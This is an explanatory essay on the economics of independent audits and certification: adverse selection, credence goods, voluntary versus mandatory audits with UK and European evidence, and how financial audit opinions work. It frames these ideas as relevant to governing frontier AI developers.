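# Third-party audits and certification as market governance, and what they offer for AI companies

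## What problem does an independent audit solve?

In a third-party audit, someone independent of both the firm and those who rely on the result examines the firm's claims or practices against stated criteria. This often leads to certification, a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Accountants audit company accounts, laboratories test electrical fittings, and several organisations now assess the companies that build the most capable AI models. The need for such checks arises from information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows something about quality or risk that the other side cannot observe.

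### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) used the example of used cars to show how this asymmetry can affect a market (a "lemon" is a bad used car). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, said the article was probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

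In a simple example, five sellers each hold one good, and the goods are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to buyers. Each seller values their own good at 80% of that, so the lowest prices they will accept are 16, 32, 48, 64 and 80. Every good is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all five should be sold. But buyers cannot tell who holds which good, so they offer everyone the average value, 60.

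| Buyers offer | Goods still for sale at that price | Goods withdrawn | Average value of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20, 40, 60 | 80, 100 | 40 |
| 40 | 20, 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | none | 20 |

All five trades would have created 60 in value, a fifth of the 300 the goods are worth to buyers. The one trade that still happens creates 4. Nobody lied or miscalculated. The owner of the best good leaves because its quality raises the average price for every seller but earns its owner nothing extra. Economists call it adverse selection when sellers of better goods leave a market because buyers can't judge quality and will pay only an average price.

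In Akerlof's own version, no cars sell. Quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners with *x* below *p* offer their cars. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, less than the price.

The market does not always collapse. If the five sellers valued their goods at 60% of what they are worth to buyers, instead of 80%, the owner of the best good would accept the opening offer of 60 and all five goods would sell. The problem is worst where high quality costs a lot to supply relative to the average price.

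Buyers can also know something that sellers don't. As health insurance premiums rise, the applicants who remain are increasingly those who expect to need treatment. Akerlof pointed to American hospital insurance in 1956, which covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. Most people had cover through an employer, so retirement probably explains part of the drop. Lenders face the same problem with borrowers. In the India of Akerlof's day, city banks lent at 6 to 10% while village moneylenders charged 15 to 50%, and an outsider who tried to profit from the difference was likely to attract the borrowers whom the moneylender knew to avoid.

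*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. A careful developer bears the cost of its safety work, while a less careful one can make similar claims while spending less. This argument is theoretical and hard to test. *Endogenous Entry in Markets with Unobserved Quality* (Creane and Jeitschko, 2012) gives one reason, which is that sellers who foresee that entering a market would make it collapse stay out, so the collapse never happens. In the paper's example, ten sellers share a market, half with good products that cost 2.20 to supply and half with poor ones that cost 1.50. The price is 2.25. An eleventh seller would push it down to about 2.03, which is below the good sellers' cost, so they would quit. Buyers would then pay less for the remaining products,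 and the price would end no higher than 1.50. Because no eleventh seller enters, an observer would find ten firms with unusually high profits and no visible lemons problem.

### Hidden care and unknowable quality

Moral hazard arises when a firm takes less care because others cannot see how much care it takes. It concerns what the firm does, while adverse selection concerns what a seller already has. Suppose a firm could spend $5 on precautions that would spare its customers an expected loss of $15. If customers cannot observe the spending, they will not pay extra for it, so the firm keeps the $5. Even a well-run firm with a good product has this incentive.

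The economist Bengt Holmstrom (1979) traced moral hazard to actions that contracts can't specify because nobody can observe them. The natural remedy is to spend money on monitoring, but complete monitoring is usually impossible or too expensive, so contracts rely on imperfect estimates of what the firm did. An audit is one such estimate. A single inspection before the sale can sort good cars from bad ones, but moral hazard calls for continuing checks, because a firm that passed an inspection in January can cut its precautions in February.

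How much buyers need outside help also depends on when, if ever, they can tell what they bought. Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying (the style of a dress), from experience qualities, which a buyer discovers only through use (the taste of canned tuna). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards.

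Car repair is the usual example. A customer whose car runs again knows that the repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, separate three ways to exploit this ignorance: doing too little, doing too much, and charging for work that was never done. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. Doctors may like surgery less than other people do, which could explain the difference. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, describe a field experiment in Athens that offers stronger evidence of exploitation, because the researchers varied what taxi passengers appeared to know. Drivers took the seemingly ignorant passengers on significantly longer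 detours.

Economists disagree about how far competition can stop experts from defrauding their customers. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts choose to be honest if customers are all alike, if taking a diagnosis to another expert is wasteful, and if customers can either verify which treatment they received or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Chiu and Karni let customers differ in their patience and in how burdensome they find seeking a second opinion, and find no equilibrium without fraud. Real customers do differ in these ways, so the optimistic result looks fragile.

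Safety is often a credence quality too, because serious failures can be too rare for buyers to learn about from experience. If a machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous failure each year, 99% of its owners will have seen nothing wrong after ten years, and their experience will be almost identical to that of people with a far safer machine. Creane and Jeitschko make a similar point about labels such as "fair trade", which a buyer cannot check by consuming the product. Buyers can inspect search goods themselves, and they can learn from using experience goods and switch. For credence goods, they need someone with expertise and access to check on their behalf.

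### Audits, certificates and ratings

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) sets the standard international vocabulary for such checks and classifies them by who performs them. A firm that examines itself performs a first-party check, and a customer that examines its supplier performs a second-party check. Someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user performs a third-party check. An outside consultant who carries out a firm's internal audit under the firm's control still performs a first-party check.

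An audit gathers information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far something meets requirements fixed in advance. An auditor may find that it falls well short, but a certifier issues a certificate only if it meets the requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. A rating places a firm or product on a scale, as John Moody did for bonds from 1909. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) notes that some raters work from public information and need no cooperation from the firm. Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion is meant to give its readers, not a promise of compensation. ISO/IEC state that a certificate does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

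The five sellers illustrate why the difference between a certificate and a rating matters. Suppose a free and perfectly accurate inspector certifies every good worth 60 or more. Certified goods are then worth 80 on average, so buyers offer 80, which is just enough for the owner of the best good, and all three certified sellers accept. If the pass mark is 40 instead, certified goods average 70, so the owner of the best one leaves. The average then falls to 60, and the owner of the good worth 80 leaves too. The gains from trade are 52 out of a possible 60 with the higher pass mark and 24 with the lower one, although the inspector is equally accurate in both cases. These totals include the worst good, which sells uncertified either way. A rating that reported each good's value would recover the full 60.

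Every audit involves four roles: the firm checked, the auditor, whoever pays, and whoever relies on the result. One party can fill two of them. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. The manufacturers were the firms checked, and they had reason to pay because a good result set them apart from inferior competitors. Insurers and householders could rely on the findings. When a local health board inspects a restaurant, the public can both pay for the inspection and rely on the result. Under the auditee-pays model, the firm chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

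### Governing through markets

An auditor usually has no power to punish anyone. An audit has force because other people can act on its findings. A buyer can go elsewhere, a lender can charge more, an investor can decline to invest, and an insurer can refuse cover. This is the idea behind "market governance". *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) uses the term for tools that align financial incentives with social or economic goals, including auditing, insurance, procurement and investors' due diligence (the checks investors make before committing money).

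Dranove and Jin report that many American health insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without the industry's own credential, so hospitals have a reason to seek it whether or not any law requires it. Market governance can also work alongside a legal mandate. The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires public companies to file audited accounts every year, but investors use those accounts to decide what a company's shares are worth.

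Tomei and colleagues model a project's value to an investor as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ measures the investor's dislike of risk. If the expected return is 100, the spread is 40 and λ is 0.5, the project is worth 80. If a credible audit convinces the investor that the spread is only 20, the project is worth 90, and the firm can raise money on better terms without changing the project. An audit that uncovers trouble lowers the project's value to the investor.

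Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) covers only private returns. It excludes externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside the transaction, unless something like a fine or a lawsuit brings them into the calculation. They also do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Their main example of auditing is the video-calling company Zoom, which faced criticism over its security during the pandemic, hired two security firms to examine its systems, and then introduced end-to-end encryption. The criticism was also pushing Zoom to improve its security, so it is unclear from this case how much the audits added.

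Audits have alternatives, some of which Akerlof listed. A warranty moves the risk of failure from buyer to seller, but it works only if the buyer can see the failure and trace it to the product. Dranove and Jin observe that televisions carry warranties and hospital care almost never does. Customers can punish a brand by not buying from it again, but only if they notice something wrong. Liability makes a firm pay for harm if the victim can prove the cause and the firm has enough money. All of these depend on evidence that, for a credence good, may appear too late or never.

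Direct regulation can act earlier. A regulator can set a minimum standard and close down firms that fall below it, whatever their customers think, so it can protect bystanders when buyers' choices often do not. But a minimum standard does not distinguish among the firms above it, and the regulator also knows less than the firms it oversees. In practice these arrangements overlap. A regulator can require an audit, an insurer can use it to price a policy, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company using an AI system could cite an audit in court as evidence of reasonable care.

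### Three conditions

An audit can change how a firm behaves only if it is accurate, its result reaches people who can act on it, and their response leaves the firm worse off.

An inspection that wrongly passes bad goods half the time can achieve nothing, even if it never fails good ones. Suppose the inspector with the pass mark of 60 has a 50% chance of wrongly passing each of the two worst goods, and buyers know this. A certified good is then worth 67.5 on average, too little for the owner of the best one to sell. Without that good, the average is about 57, and the owner of the good worth 80 leaves too. The average then drops to 45, below the 48 that the next seller needs, and then to 30, below the 32 that the seller after that needs. Only the good worth 20 still sells, as it would without an inspector.

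An accurate audit result may not reach the people who need it, or may reach them in a form they cannot use. A report seen only by the firm's managers may help them fix a fault, but it gives lenders no reason to charge the firm more. A report only specialists can understand does little for ordinary customers unless someone translates it into a grade, a price or a refusal to insure.

The last condition depends on the market around the firm. A customer with no other supplier may read a damning report and buy anyway, and an investor who expects large profits may accept the risk. Customers and investors are best placed to punish the firm, but they have little reason to do so when the harm would fall mostly on outsiders.

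## When do sellers volunteer to be checked?

A seller whose good is better than average loses money when buyers cannot tell goods apart, so it may want to be checked even if no law requires it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this motive can be strong enough to make almost every seller disclose its quality. In this process, called unravelling, sellers disclose one after another, from the best down, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality.

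### From the best seller down

Five sellers have goods worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to buyers. The goods are already made and have no value to the sellers, so all five always sell. In Akerlof's market, by contrast, the better sellers withdrew because they valued their own goods. Each seller knows its own quality, and buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth. If no seller can prove its quality, each gets the average, 60.

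Now suppose an inspector will verify any seller's quality truthfully and for free. The seller at 100 accepts, because proof raises its price from 60 to 100. The four remaining goods are worth 50 on average, so buyers offer 50 for each, and the seller at 80 does better by disclosing. The offer for unverified goods drops to 40, so the seller at 60 discloses. It then drops to 30, and the seller at 40 discloses too. The seller at 20 gains nothing by disclosing or staying silent, since buyers can already infer that its good is worth 20. Dranove and Jin point out that a law requiring disclosure would be unnecessary in such a market.

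An audit fee stops the process early, because a seller discloses only if its quality, less the fee, exceeds what buyers offer for undisclosed goods. With a fee of 15, the sellers at 100, 80 and 60 still disclose in turn, but the seller at 40 would keep only 25, so it stays silent and takes the 30 that buyers offer. With a fee of 25, the seller at 60 stays silent as well. The table shows what each seller keeps after paying any fee.

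| Quality | No inspector | Free check | Fee of 15 | Fee of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 85 | 75 |
| 80 | 60 | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 40 (silent) |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 30 (silent) | 40 (silent) |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 (silent) | 40 (silent) |

The seller at 60 pays the fee of 15 and keeps 45, less than it had before an inspector was available. It volunteers only because the better sellers' disclosures have reduced what it would get by staying silent. With a fee of 25, the same is true of the seller at 80, and only the best seller gains from audits.

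With so few sellers, the outcome can also depend on what buyers expect. If buyers assumed from the start that a silent seller's goods were worth 20, the seller at 40 would pay the fee of 15, because that leaves 25 instead of 20. Expectations no longer change the outcome if there are many sellers with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100. When everyone below a cutoff *q* stays silent, silent sellers' goods are worth *q*/2 on average. The seller at the cutoff is indifferent when *q* − *c* = *q*/2, where *c* is the fee, so the cutoff is 2*c*. Sellers below 30 stay silent at a fee of 15, the bottom half stay silent at 25, and nobody pays for a check at 50.

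In this example, audits only move money between sellers. Buyers get the same five goods with or without them, so the 45 that three sellers spend on audits, at 15 each, is a waste for society. A law requiring all five to be audited would raise the waste to 75. Dranove and Jin credit Boyan Jovanovic (1982) with the general result that mandatory disclosure is excessive when sellers stay silent only because disclosing costs money. The calculation changes if better information leads sellers to improve their goods or helps buyers choose the right ones.

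### Why sellers keep quiet

Dranove and Jin list several conditions for full unravelling besides free inspection. Sellers must know their own quality, quality must vary along a single scale, and sellers must not act strategically toward one another. Buyers must want the same things, be willing to pay for any improvement, know the range of quality on offer, and draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence.

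That last condition is hard for buyers to meet. Suppose each seller meets one buyer, and six in ten buyers are inattentive, so they treat a silent good as average and offer 60. If the sellers whose goods are worth 20 and 40 keep quiet, the attentive buyers offer 30, and a silent seller gets 48 on average. The seller with the good worth 40 therefore has no reason to disclose, even if disclosure is free, and the inattentive buyers pay 60 for goods worth 30 on average. Dranove and Jin suggest that hospitals can stay silent about poor scores partly because patients stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average.

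Sellers may also not know their own quality. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) traces this point to Ronald Dye (1985). Suppose there are ten sellers, two at each quality level, and only one of each pair has a test result. The five untested sellers can't prove their quality, which averages 60, and buyers can't tell them from sellers hiding a bad result. If the tested sellers at 20 and 40 keep quiet, the seven silent sellers' goods average about 51, which is more than either could get by disclosing. So those two stay silent, even though disclosure is free and buyers reason perfectly.

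Asseyer and Weksler then ask who would choose to get tested. In their model, no seller knows its good's quality at first, a monopoly certifier sells the test, and buyers cannot see which sellers paid for it. Suppose a good is equally likely to be worth 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 to buyers, and is worth five-sixths as much to a seller who keeps it, or 50 on average. With an exact test, the certifier earns the most by charging 18, and five in nine sellers buy the test. Sellers whose goods score 20 or 40 hide the result and sell at 50, the same price as untested goods, so buyers learn the quality of only one good in three.

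Every seller would pay a fee of 10 for a cruder test that reported only whether a good was worth 100. A good that failed would be worth 50 on average, no less than buyers would offer for an untested one, so sellers would have no reason to hide a failure. Both tests earn the certifier an average of 10 per seller. If each certificate costs something to issue, the certifier prefers the exact test because it requires fewer certificates, but the crude test gives the market more information.

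Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, also favour broad grades, but for a different reason. When checks are costly, a middling seller won't pay to prove a middling score, but it may pay for a pass shared with better sellers. The voluntary American Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, compulsory for large appliances, gives the exact figures.

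A duty to disclose can even make sellers avoid learning about their own products. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results.

The other conditions fail in ordinary markets too. Unravelling starts with the best seller, so buyers have to agree on which one that is. If half of them want a light laptop and half want a sturdy one, no seller is clearly the best, and buyers can't be sure what a seller's silence implies. Two rivals may both stay silent because publishing their quality would help customers compare them, which would push prices down. A hospital that is already full gains little from proving it is good. If disclosure would reveal that a whole industry's products are worse than people think, even the best firm may keep quiet. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted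 to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, although some cigarettes are less harmful than others.

### A certifier with its own interests

In the unravelling story, the inspector has no interests of its own. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) instead models a certifier that chooses what to reveal to maximize its profit. In a broad class of markets, a monopolist certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

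The five sellers from the start of this section show why. If the certifier reports exact quality and charges everyone the same fee, it can earn at most 90, by charging 30 each to the sellers at 60, 80 and 100. Suppose it instead charges 50 for a certificate that proves only that the seller bought it. If everyone except the worst seller buys one, certified goods average 70, and buyers correctly value the uncertified one at 20. After the fee, each certified seller keeps 20, the same as it would get without a certificate. The certifier collects 200 of the 300 that buyers pay, and buyers learn only which good is the worst.

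A certifier that charges every seller the same fee can't charge more than its least eager customer will pay. An exact grade is worth little to a seller of middling quality, so offering exact grades keeps the fee low for everyone, whereas a certificate that reveals nothing about quality is worth the same to every seller. If some goods are worth less to buyers than to their owners, the certifier also has to screen those out, and a minimal standard is enough to do so.

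This result depends on the strong assumptions that sellers know their quality perfectly and cannot change it, that the certifier has no rival, and that buyers interpret a missing certificate in the way that suits the certifier. If no seller bought the empty certificate, uncertified goods would sell for 60 and no seller would have a reason to start paying for it.

The answer changes when sellers can choose their quality. If a careful firm and a careless one receive the same certificate, neither has a reason to spend money on care, so the certifier must reveal information to create incentives, as *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes. Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001) finds that a certifier does raise quality in this case, although not to the level that fully informed buyers would produce. For anyone who hopes that audits will make firms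 safer, this model is both more relevant and more encouraging.

In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) consider sellers who only partly know their own quality. A certifier can then supply two kinds of information, what sellers already know and what only a new test would reveal. In their model, a monopolist certifier reveals everything sellers already know. It can do so by publicly offering the same test, which itself reveals nothing, at many different prices. A seller confident of its quality picks a high price. Buyers see the choice and pay more for the good, but the higher fee offsets the whole gain, so no seller profits from overstating its confidence.

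Real testing is less attractive to this monopolist. Confident sellers value a good test most. If the certifier offered one cheaply to less confident sellers, the confident ones would want the same deal, and the certifier would have to charge them less. In Celik and Strausz's running example, buyers adjust how much they buy to the quality they expect. The market creates a surplus of 0.25 without a certifier, about 0.33 if buyers learn what sellers know, and 0.5 if tests reveal the quality of every good. The monopolist runs no informative tests, even though they would cost it nothing, so the surplus stays at about 0.33. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should encourage certifiers to gather new evidence.

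Competition can also undermine the monopolist's scheme. Suppose a rival offers the five sellers an exact certificate for 15. The seller at 100 would keep 85 instead of 20, so it switches. The empty certificate is then worth less to the remaining sellers, which gives the next-best seller a reason to leave too. Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. But Dranove and Jin report that anything short of perfect competition usually leaves some information hidden, and that rival certifiers let sellers shop around. A seller can collect several honest ratings and publish only the best, which gives buyers too favorable an impression.

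### What British companies did when audits became optional

In 2004 the UK let more private companies skip the yearly audit of their accounts by raising the turnover limit for the exemption from £1 million to £5.6 million. Many companies that had been required to buy audits could now choose whether to, and lenders could see what they chose.

Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, used this change to separate the value of an audit from the value of choosing one. Lennox gives the main figures in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an ISCA summary for Singapore's accountants. All 5,139 small private companies in the sample had audits in 2003. In 2004, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 (33%) dropped it.

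The companies that kept the audit had the same degree of assurance in both years, but outsiders could now see that they wanted it. Their credit ratings improved, even after Lennox and Pittman controlled for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. The ratings of companies that dropped the audit got significantly worse. This decline is harder to interpret because these companies both lost the audit and revealed that they did not want it.

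*Real Effects of the Audit Choice* (Kausar, Shroff and White, 2016) studied how financing and investment changed when lenders could see whether a company had chosen to be audited. Companies that voluntarily kept an audit increased their debt by 4 to 7% and their investment by 7 to 12%. Their cost of debt fell by 4 to 9%, and their operating income rose by 6 to 12%.

Two further findings count against the possibility that companies kept their audits because they already planned to expand and borrow, which would make the audit a result of growth and not a cause. First, the effects were stronger for companies that were short of finance and weaker for those with other ways to reassure lenders, as one would expect if choosing an audit gave lenders information. Second, when companies moved back under compulsory audits, lenders could no longer tell whether they wanted to be audited. Those companies'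 debt and investment fell and their borrowing costs rose, even though they were still audited.

Not every company gets this benefit. Norway exempted its smallest companies from mandatory audits in 2011, and John Christian Langli (2015) found no sign that those dropping the audit paid higher interest or had more trouble getting credit. They each saved a net NOK 20,000 (€2,000) or so. A bank may know the owner of such a small company well enough not to need an audit as a signal.

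### How a mandate can destroy information

Suppose careful and careless firms each want to borrow £100,000, and a lender cannot tell them apart. Careful firms have a 5% chance of losing it all and careless firms have a 15% chance, so the expected losses are £5,000 and £15,000. An audit costs a careful firm £3,000. It costs a careless firm £12,000, because its books need repair and the auditor may find something embarrassing. If audits are voluntary and audited firms pay £10,000 less in interest, to match the difference in expected losses, careful firms will get audited and careless firms won't, because the audit would cost them more than it saves. The lender can then tell the two groups apart by who has an audit, without reading the reports.

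If the law requires every firm to have an audit, the lender sees 100 audited firms with an average expected loss of £9,000 and charges them all accordingly. A careful firm pays £4,000 more interest than before, for the same audit. This assumes the reports don't distinguish careful firms from the rest. In the unravelling story, a mandate doesn't do this damage because the inspector publishes each seller's exact quality, which is more informative than the seller's decision to be inspected. A mandate destroys information only to the extent that the choice to be audited revealed more than the report does, which is most likely when almost every audited firm receives the same clean opinion.

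### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for mandatory audits is that other lenders, future shareholders and suppliers can use reliable accounts without helping to pay for them, so firms left to themselves will buy too few audits. Minnis and Shroff (2017), in *Why Regulate Private Firm Disclosure and Auditing?*, add that companies learn from each other's accounts. They cite evidence that American firms invest better in industries where more companies are publicly traded and therefore have to publish their accounts. The pattern does not appear in Britain, where private companies publish theirs too.

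A mandate can also spare each lender from negotiating its own reporting terms, and a common format makes firms easier to compare. The state can back the rules with criminal penalties, which matter when business owners have too little money for a fine to deter them.

Much of this evidence supports publishing accounts more clearly than it supports auditing them. When Minnis and Shroff surveyed more than 2,000 European companies, firms overwhelmingly said they would not file accounts publicly unless forced to, yet most supported a rule that made everyone file. Most wanted the audit requirement removed, because they had private reasons to buy an audit, such as cheaper loans, and saw little benefit to anyone else. Companies that pay for audits have an interest in giving that answer, and it looks doubtful for tax. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory* (2023) examined small Swedish companies after a 2010 reform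 and found that the income tax burden of voluntarily audited firms fell by 19% relative to firms that still faced a mandate, or about SEK 15,000 (€1,500) each. An owner who buys an audit to satisfy a bank may not want one that also satisfies the tax office. The Swedish evidence gives mandates less support on fraud, as *Does an Audit Mandate Reduce Fraud* found no sign that compulsory audits reduced it.

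Mandatory audits impose fees and remove the signal a company sends by volunteering, and established companies may lobby for rules that protect them from newcomers. A more basic problem is that a firm forced to buy an audit can look for a cheap one. Among the companies Lennox and Pittman studied, those that later dropped the audit had paid an average of £4,270 in the last compulsory year, compared with £5,680 for those that kept it. The gap remained after controls for company size and audit firm.

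Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, found the same tendency across the European Union. Compulsory audits create demand mainly from smaller companies, and smaller audit firms with less experienced auditors meet that demand. In Germany, a mandate raised a company's chance of having an audit by 63 percentage points. But among audited companies, those just above the size threshold were much less likely than those just below it to use one of the four largest accounting firms, which the researchers treat as a mark of quality. When a country extended its mandate to another 10% of companies, the number of audit firms grew by 7%. The researchers found no significant gains in productivity or tax collection.

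Under this theory, the case for compulsory audits is strongest where the people who need the audit cannot ask for one, such as a tax office or a bystander at risk from a firm's product. It is weakest for a small company whose bank can refuse to lend without audited accounts. For cases in between, a lighter rule would require every company to state publicly whether it has had an audit, and by whom, but let it decide whether to buy one. Choosing an audit would remain a signal, and the lack of one would be harder to overlook, although lenders and customers would still have to care about the difference.

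## What does a financial audit tell investors and lenders?

A clean audit opinion means that a company's accounts are probably free of errors large enough to mislead investors and lenders. The company could still be badly run, unsafe to lend to or overpriced.

### From the accounts to the opinion

When a furniture wholesaler reports a yearly profit of $10 million, the managers who prepared the accounts are claiming that the sofas in the warehouse exist and belong to the company, that the list of unpaid bills is complete, and that customers owe the amounts shown. The auditor tests these claims against accounting rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American public companies. Under its general standard, *AS 1000*, managers are responsible for the accounts and the auditor is responsible for the opinion on them.

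The auditor first works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 2110* requires auditors to study the company's business and finances, compare its figures with what they would expect, and question its managers. Auditors also read the top executives' pay contracts, since a bonus for hitting a profit target gives an executive a reason to inflate profit.

The auditor next sets the materiality threshold, the size at which an error starts to matter. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. The test doesn't include a number, so auditors often begin with a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $500,000 for the wholesaler.

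Suppose the auditor finds that the company has overvalued its inventory by $300,000 and left out a bill for $150,000, so its true profit is $9.55 million. Because the errors total only $450,000, the managers can leave them uncorrected and still get a clean opinion, and investors never hear of them. If the auditor finds another missing bill, for $100,000, the total reaches $550,000, and the managers must correct the accounts or accept a worse opinion.

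The PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* tells auditors to weigh qualitative factors as well as the size of errors. If the wholesaler's managers earned a bonus for reaching $10 million, even the first $450,000 in errors could be material, because the managers would have missed the target without them.

The auditor also examines the company's internal controls, which are its own procedures for preventing and catching errors, fraud or safety failures. At the wholesaler, one employee might have to approve each payment before another sends it. The auditor can follow some payments through the system to see whether the approvals happen. Good controls reduce how much other testing the auditor needs to do. Suppose the auditor will accept a 4% risk of signing off accounts with a material error. If there is a 40% chance that such an error has got past the company's controls, the auditor's own tests can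 miss no more than one in ten. If weak controls raise that chance to 80%, the tests can miss no more than one in twenty.

Checking every transaction would cost too much, so the auditor takes samples. If an auditor picks 60 of 10,000 invoices at random and 5% of the 10,000 are wrong, the chance that the sample contains no wrong invoices is only about 5%. If 2% are wrong, that chance is about 30%, and if just one invoice is forged, the auditor would miss it more than 99 times in 100. Auditors improve these odds by individually checking the largest and strangest items, but a thief who knows this can keep each theft small and ordinary.

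Auditors check some items with outsiders, by asking the bank to confirm the company's balance or asking customers to confirm what they owe. These replies are harder for the company to fake than its own ledger. But a customer who confirms a debt may be unable to pay it, and a customer taking part in a fraud can confirm a debt that doesn't exist.

At the end, the auditor gives one of four kinds of opinion.

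| Opinion | Meaning | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Uncorrected errors total $450,000, with no bonus at stake |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a specific problem | Managers refuse to correct errors of $550,000 |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are misleading | Half the reported sales never happened |
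| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to give an opinion | A fire destroyed the sales records |

An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for the next year must add a "going concern" paragraph to the audit report. The opinion can still be clean, since the accounts of a company close to bankruptcy may be accurate.

### Why the assurance is only "reasonable"

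A clean opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which AS 1000 defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The PCAOB's *AS 1001*, which AS 1000 replaced, attributed this limit to the nature of audit evidence and of fraud. Auditors check samples, so they can miss misstatements, and many figures in the accounts are estimates about the future. People who commit fraud also forge documents and lie to auditors.

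The standards don't define "reasonable" as a percentage, but a hypothetical example shows how an audit helps investors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies draft materially wrong accounts, and their auditors make 45 of them fix the problem. The other five still publish wrong accounts with clean opinions. The audits have cut the risk for someone reading one company's accounts from 5% to 0.5%, but a bank that lends to all 1,000 companies should still expect to be misled by five of them.

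### Why managers accept an audit

In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave a reason why managers might want to be audited. Managers who run a company with other people's money can spend it on themselves, gamble with it or hide their losses. Investors expect some of this, so they pay less for the company's shares, and lenders charge it more interest. Owners who manage their own companies bear that cost even if they are honest, so they gain from anything, such as an audit, that reassures outsiders and costs less than it saves.

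Suppose a company wants to borrow $1 million for a year, and the lender thinks there is a 3% chance that it will lose the whole sum because the company's accounts are misleading. The lender adds $30,000 to the interest to cover that risk. If an audit costing $15,000 cuts the chance to 1%, the extra interest falls to $10,000 and the company is $5,000 better off. Even identical companies would buy audits for this reason, because a manager who expects an audit is less likely to cheat. In the unravelling story, by contrast, a seller pays for a check to prove that its goods are better than average.

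In 1983, Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman supported this argument with evidence that English merchant guilds and early companies arranged audits long before any law required them, which suggests that audits are more than a burden governments impose. The argument is weaker for a hired manager who owns few shares and plans to leave soon, because other people bear most of the cost of investors' distrust.

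### What lenders did with audited figures

Researchers can test this on American private companies, because the law generally lets these companies choose whether to have an audit. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2010) used 26,005 yearly sets of accounts from 12,802 such companies. About 23% of the accounts had a full audit. The rest had either a review, which gives limited assurance, or a compilation, in which an accountant puts the figures in order but gives no assurance.

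Audited companies paid 0.64 percentage points less interest, after adjustments for their finances, size, industry and choice to be audited. The average company had debts of $3.6 million, so it would save about $23,000 a year, while an audit cost roughly $15,000 to $25,000. When Minnis compared only companies of similar size, the gap shrank to 0.42 points, or about $15,000 a year on the same debt, which barely covers the cheapest audit. This may be why most of the companies were not audited.

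Lenders also relied more on audited figures. Companies with stronger finances paid lower interest rates whether or not they had an audit, but the reduction was larger for audited companies. For example, lenders prefer borrowers to have property and equipment that could be sold after a default. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the share of assets held in this form cut the interest rate by 0.39 percentage points more for audited companies than for unaudited ones. The British reform raised the question of whether lenders value the audit itself or only a company's willingness to have one. This result suggests that they value the audit itself, because they would have little reason to give audited numbers more weight if the audit were purely a signal.

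Audited accounts were a better guide to a company's future cash flow. A model based on the current year's accounts explained 28.7% of the variation in the next year's cash flow for audited companies, compared with 20.4% for unaudited ones. The difference was greatest for accruals, the entries that record income or costs before any cash moves. These include estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills, that managers can easily get wrong or distort.

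The size of the interest saving is much less certain. In *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, Cassar (2011) found several problems with a later draft that put it at 0.69 percentage points. The data contained no loan terms, so Minnis had to estimate each company's interest rate by dividing its interest payments by its debts. An audit can change that estimate without changing the loan. If a company pays $70,000 in interest on reported debts of $1 million, its rate appears to be 7%. If an auditor then finds another $50,000 of debt that the company had left out, the rate appears to be 6.67%, even though the interest payments are the same. That difference would account for about half of the estimated saving.

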